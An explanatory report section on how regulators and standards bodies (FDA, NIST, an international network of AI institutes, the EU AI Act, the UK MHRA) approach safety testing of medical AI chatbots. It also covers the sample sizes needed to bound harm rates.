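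Companies can also wait for complaints and incident reports, which cost less but capture few of the errors that occur. Staff at Penda filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week clinic study, about one for every 3,300 visits. Korom and colleagues' error figures imply that physicians saw a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Most of those errors probably did no lasting harm, but the reports would be useless for estimating how common errors are. They were more useful for explaining failures, including one that a benchmark of the model's advice would have counted as a success. In that case, an infant died after the assistant had raised several red alerts, at a time when the software did not reliably display them.

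Reviewers' standards matter as well as their numbers. Penda's staff audited 100 outputs from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none unsafe, although they couldn't assess one of them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review by physicians of 1,469 of the 36,670 consultations in which clinicians had used that version over three months. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and the clinician's final notes reflected it in 67 of those. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the first audit's standard, that audit would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding none. The tool may have changed in the meantime, but the two groups of reviewers probably also differed in what they called harmful.

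Follow-up of the 115 cases found no patient who had come to harm, which the consultation records alone could not have shown. The developer of a public chatbot can rarely follow up with users. The chatbot's logs show the advice but not whether the user took it, and a user who is badly hurt may stop writing. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has happened, which is too late when the harm is so severe that one case is too many.

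## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Official bodies in the US, the EU and the UK have published documents on testing or regulating AI, and an international network of AI institutes has published advice. In these documents, the US and EU bodies and the international network ask for careful scoring or valid results, but none requires a minimum number of scenarios, runs or raters for a safety test.

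### A discussion paper, not guidance

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, covers testing in more detail than the other documents from regulators. In an FDA news release, Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, called the planned approach a potential model for regulators around the world.

The paper has no legal force and isn't guidance, even in draft. The FDA states that the paper does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA wants what it learns to inform future guidance.

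That guidance may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, the FDA developed policy through decisions on individual products, and it may do so again. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, a product in which a language model talks to patients but treatment follows a fixed protocol supervised by clinicians.

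The discussion paper sorts a device's functions by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. From least to most independent, the software can give information, urge a particular action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though both are only advice. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive.

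Riskier devices would need more evidence, but the FDA doesn't say how much more. Covington notes that the paper doesn't assign a level of scrutiny to any part of the risk grid or connect the grid to the three existing legal classes of medical device.

### Ten things to test

The FDA's approach is modeled on medical licensing. Testers can't ask a chatbot every question a patient might ask, just as examiners can't test a student on every case she will meet in her career. Testers would first give a device what Digital Health Insights compares to a "board exam", then run a more realistic trial.

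The FDA calls the exam *benchmarking*. Developers would select up to ten elements for it, based on the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the elements.

| Element | Failures that testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation, drifting off topic in long conversations, needless refusals |
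| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Errors about current guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Wrong doses or units, accepting implausible values |
| Communication | Language that patients can't follow, lack of empathy, pressure |
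| Reliability | Different answers on repeated runs, after rewording or in long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects, accents or levels of literacy |
| Acting as an agent | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval |

This list sets a much higher standard than most published benchmarks could meet. It calls for testers to count needless refusals as failures, repeat runs, and examine the finished product instead of the model inside it. But it would require a lot of testing. Suppose a developer had to show that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies for every combination of five dialects and four levels of literacy. The developer would need 299 scenarios without a miss for each of the 20 combinations, or 5,980 scenarios, and these would cover only part of two of the list's elements.

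The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into models' training data, may no longer distinguish between good models, and may not represent real patients. It asks how developers could show that a benchmark is valid. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets, carry out parts of the assessment or supply expert judges. The FDA also asks how developers would allow for the differences between simulated and real data if they used simulated patients.

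### Who sets the pass mark, and who scores

Under the FDA's proposed principles, developers would fix their methods and pass marks before the test. They would base their scoring rules on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. The judges would have to be independent of both the company that sells the device and the company that made the underlying model.

The FDA adds that this independence would still matter "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". An AI judge could therefore be acceptable, but not for a device built on the same model. DeepSeek-R1's scoring of its own answers in the CSEDB study would not meet this principle, nor would GPT-4o's scoring of its own conversations in the suicide-risk study.

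Innolitics concludes that developers must also check an AI judge against responses that people have scored. This is good advice, but the condition appears to be the consultancy's own. Innolitics suggests that people could score 1,000 of 10,000 reports to prepare a judge for the rest. In the earlier example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a validation sample of 1,000 gave an upper confidence bound of about 0.7%, so scoring 1,000 reports could support a limit of 1% but not 0.5%.

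A pass mark fixed in advance can still be the wrong one. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should set acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary and whose software may keep changing. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing methods. The criticism is fair because a developer can't calculate a sample size until it knows what harm rate it has to rule out.

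### Trying the device in a clinic

A benchmark may not show how a device performs with real users, so the FDA would add *clinical confirmation*. This could take five forms, in order of increasing rigour:

1. The device answers questions from past patients, with synthetic cases added where real ones are scarce.
2. The device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs don't affect anyone's care. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
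3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases.
5. Investigators run a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. This is reasonable for software that sorts records, but less reasonable for a chatbot that advises the public. In the first two forms, no patient acts on the device's answers, so neither could have shown the problem that Bean, Payne and colleagues found in their British experiment. Chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but users failed to pick it out.

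The FDA concedes that these designs "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks how developers should choose outcomes and sample sizes. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty.

The answer will depend heavily on what the device is compared with. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests a clinical reference standard, the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or a typical clinician in practice. It also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would get without the device, which might be a delayed appointment with a specialist or no care.

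If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases, showing that its rate is below a fixed limit of 3% would take about 2,050 cases, with the usual 2.5% risk of wrongly passing it and 80% power. Showing instead that it is no more than one percentage point worse than clinicians, who also give dangerous advice 2% of the time, would take about 3,080 cases for the chatbot and as many for the clinicians, or three times as many answers to score. Giving both the same cases could reduce that number. But the comparison can be made without knowing in advance how often clinicians go wrong.

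### Less certainty before release

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Developers could rerun the benchmark on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and how to test those agents.

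Innolitics strongly favours the idea, arguing that a study before release tests a single version of the product, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring can catch failures that no study would have predicted. Innolitics works for device developers, who would save money under this arrangement, but its point about versions holds for products that change often.

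Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after a device's release to settle some remaining questions about its effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in practice, and it may be reluctant again.

Whether the exchange makes sense depends on which evidence the developer postpones. If the FDA let a developer show before release that its chatbot gives dangerous advice less than 3% of the time, instead of less than 1%, a test with no failures would need 99 scenarios instead of 299. If the true rate was just under 3% and the chatbot had 10,000 conversations in its first week, almost 300 of them would contain dangerous advice. Clinicians who reviewed 200 conversations that week would almost certainly notice the problem, but only after the harm was done, and testing 200 fewer scenarios doesn't justify that harm.

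The case for letting developers wait until after release is stronger when evidence is expensive or impossible to get beforehand. Even the Kenyan trial of AI Consult was too small to establish whether the assistant reduced treatment failures, and few developers could run a larger trial before selling anything. A regulator could reasonably let developers collect such evidence later, provided it can take the product off the market if they don't.

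### What the comments say

The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the respondents include patients, health-care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two-part risk framework but finds it too vague. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because without them two companies could describe similar devices differently and FDA reviewers would have no common standard. It also fears that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks.

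The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that a device has general, human-like ability. It would prefer developers to list the tasks a device must do safely and report where it is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain. The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to help write the evaluation standards.

The FDA is considering whether products for patients are riskier because patients are less able to check an answer. The Chamber replies that a tool is much safer if the patient will discuss its output at a later appointment than if it recommends changing a dose today. Both points are sound, but the British experiment strengthens the FDA's when no appointment follows.

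The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. This principle fits either answer to the FDA's question about uncertainty. Other provider groups take a firmer position and want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

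Monitoring makes up for weaker testing only if somebody does it, so it matters who is responsible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how to divide that responsibility between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, but has not proposed an answer.

An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in use suggests that agreement will be hard. It drew more than 100 comments, Healthcare Dive reported. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and industry groups opposed universal requirements. The American Hospital Association took a middle position, suggesting in comments described by 24x7 that companies with detailed monitoring plans could get clearance more easily. If the FDA relaxed its pre-release requirements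 without making monitoring compulsory, patients would bear the extra uncertainty with nothing to offset it.

### Voluntary advice for testers

NIST's draft on benchmark testing, *NIST AI 800-2*, appeared on 30 January 2026, and the agency took comments until 31 March. In July the international network of AI institutes was still citing the January draft. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. (A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, supplies the statistical models.)

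NIST's draft is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks. NIST acknowledges that these can't serve every purpose of an evaluation, and recommends them particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. It expects to publish guidelines on other kinds of test later.

The network's own document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on the NIST draft and is also voluntary. Its advice agrees with much of the evidence on repeated runs and AI judges:

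- Use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items.
- Run each item several times, and expect some variation even at temperature zero.
- Check AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample.
- Report standard errors or confidence intervals with every result.
- Consider worst-case figures, not only averages, when assessing risk.

The network does give numbers for dividing up a benchmark. Testers often adjust their prompts to get the best performance out of a model, and they shouldn't report results on the items they used to do this. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test.

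This split would make a safety benchmark's final test less precise. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so only 104 to 156 would remain for that test. If the model failed on none of them, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 1.9% to 2.8%, compared with 0.6% for the full set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that large benchmarks don't need to set aside so much. A tester who runs a finished product with its normal settings has nothing to adjust and can use every item.

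The document doesn't cover refusal tests such as AdvBench, other attacks on safeguards, AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things. Most of its statistical advice would still apply in these areas, but a regulator can't cite the document as an agreed international standard for measuring harm.

### Europe and Britain

Unlike the other documents, the EU's AI Act is law. High-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't define "appropriate" in numbers. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products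 such as medical devices.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can choose to sign an official code of practice as a way to comply. For the most capable models, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

Each of these terms covers a problem that can change a harm rate severalfold. Internal validity means the result reflects the model's behaviour rather than a flaw in the test. The scaffold that dropped the answer options in Gringras's experiments would fail this requirement. External validity means the result holds in real use. Reproducibility means somebody else can repeat the test and get the same result, which a very large benchmark could achieve without being internally or externally valid.

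In Britain, an expert commission published its recommendations on 10 September in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices. The recommendations, which are not law, cover proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. In their foreword, the two doctors who chaired the commission call for evidence of a technology's benefits, safety and downstream consequences. A safety benchmark can supply only some of the evidence on safety, and none on benefits or downstream consequences.

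The table compares the documents that deal with testing.

| Document | Legal force | Sample size | Scoring and uncertainty | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | None | Asks how developers should choose it | Pass marks fixed in advance; independent judges, human or AI | AI that is not a medical device |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | No required minimum | Practices for analysing and reporting results | Everything except automated benchmarks |
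| International network's document | Voluntary | Power analysis where possible; no minimum | AI judges checked against people; error bars on results | Refusal tests, behavioural tendencies, agents, interpretation of results |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with staggered start dates | No minimum | Makers must state accuracy | Systems that are not high-risk |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | No minimum | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | Specialised systems |

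### Should regulators fix a number?

If regulators set no minimum number of test scenarios, a developer can test 100, find no failures and call its product safe, and a reviewer has no rule to cite against that claim. The Chamber's complaint about the FDA's risk grid, that similar products will face different demands if nobody defines the standard, applies here too. With a published threshold, companies would know how much testing to budget for and couldn't choose an easy target. Regulators could also compare products, which is why Innolitics welcomes the FDA's interest in shared benchmarks.

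Requiring the same number of scenarios for every harm makes little sense. Enough scenarios to check a 0.01% limit on the rate of harm would needlessly burden the makers of low-risk products, while far fewer would prove almost nothing about the rarest harms.

A fixed harm rate means little without a named scorer, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison showed. Even with a named scorer, developers would soon train their models to do well on the official test, so somebody would have to keep replacing the scenarios.

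Fixed limits can also create the sharp boundaries that worry the Chamber. If the limit were 1% for moderate harms and 0.1% for serious ones, a small change in how a company described its product could cut the scenarios it needed from 2,995 to 299. A sliding scale would avoid this. For example, the limit could be half as high for a harm that is twice as bad, which would require about twice as many scenarios. Regulators would still have to judge how bad each harm is, but a small disagreement would no longer change the amount of testing tenfold.

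Drug regulators conventionally allow the same 2.5% risk of a false success for every disease, while the number of patients in a trial depends on the drug. AI regulators could similarly set one risk of false certification for all products and a separate limit on the harm rate for each type of product.

They would need to revise those limits as products improve. If the FDA had made IDx-DR's 75% minimum sensitivity a permanent standard, the later AEYE-DS could have passed while missing almost a quarter of people with the disease.
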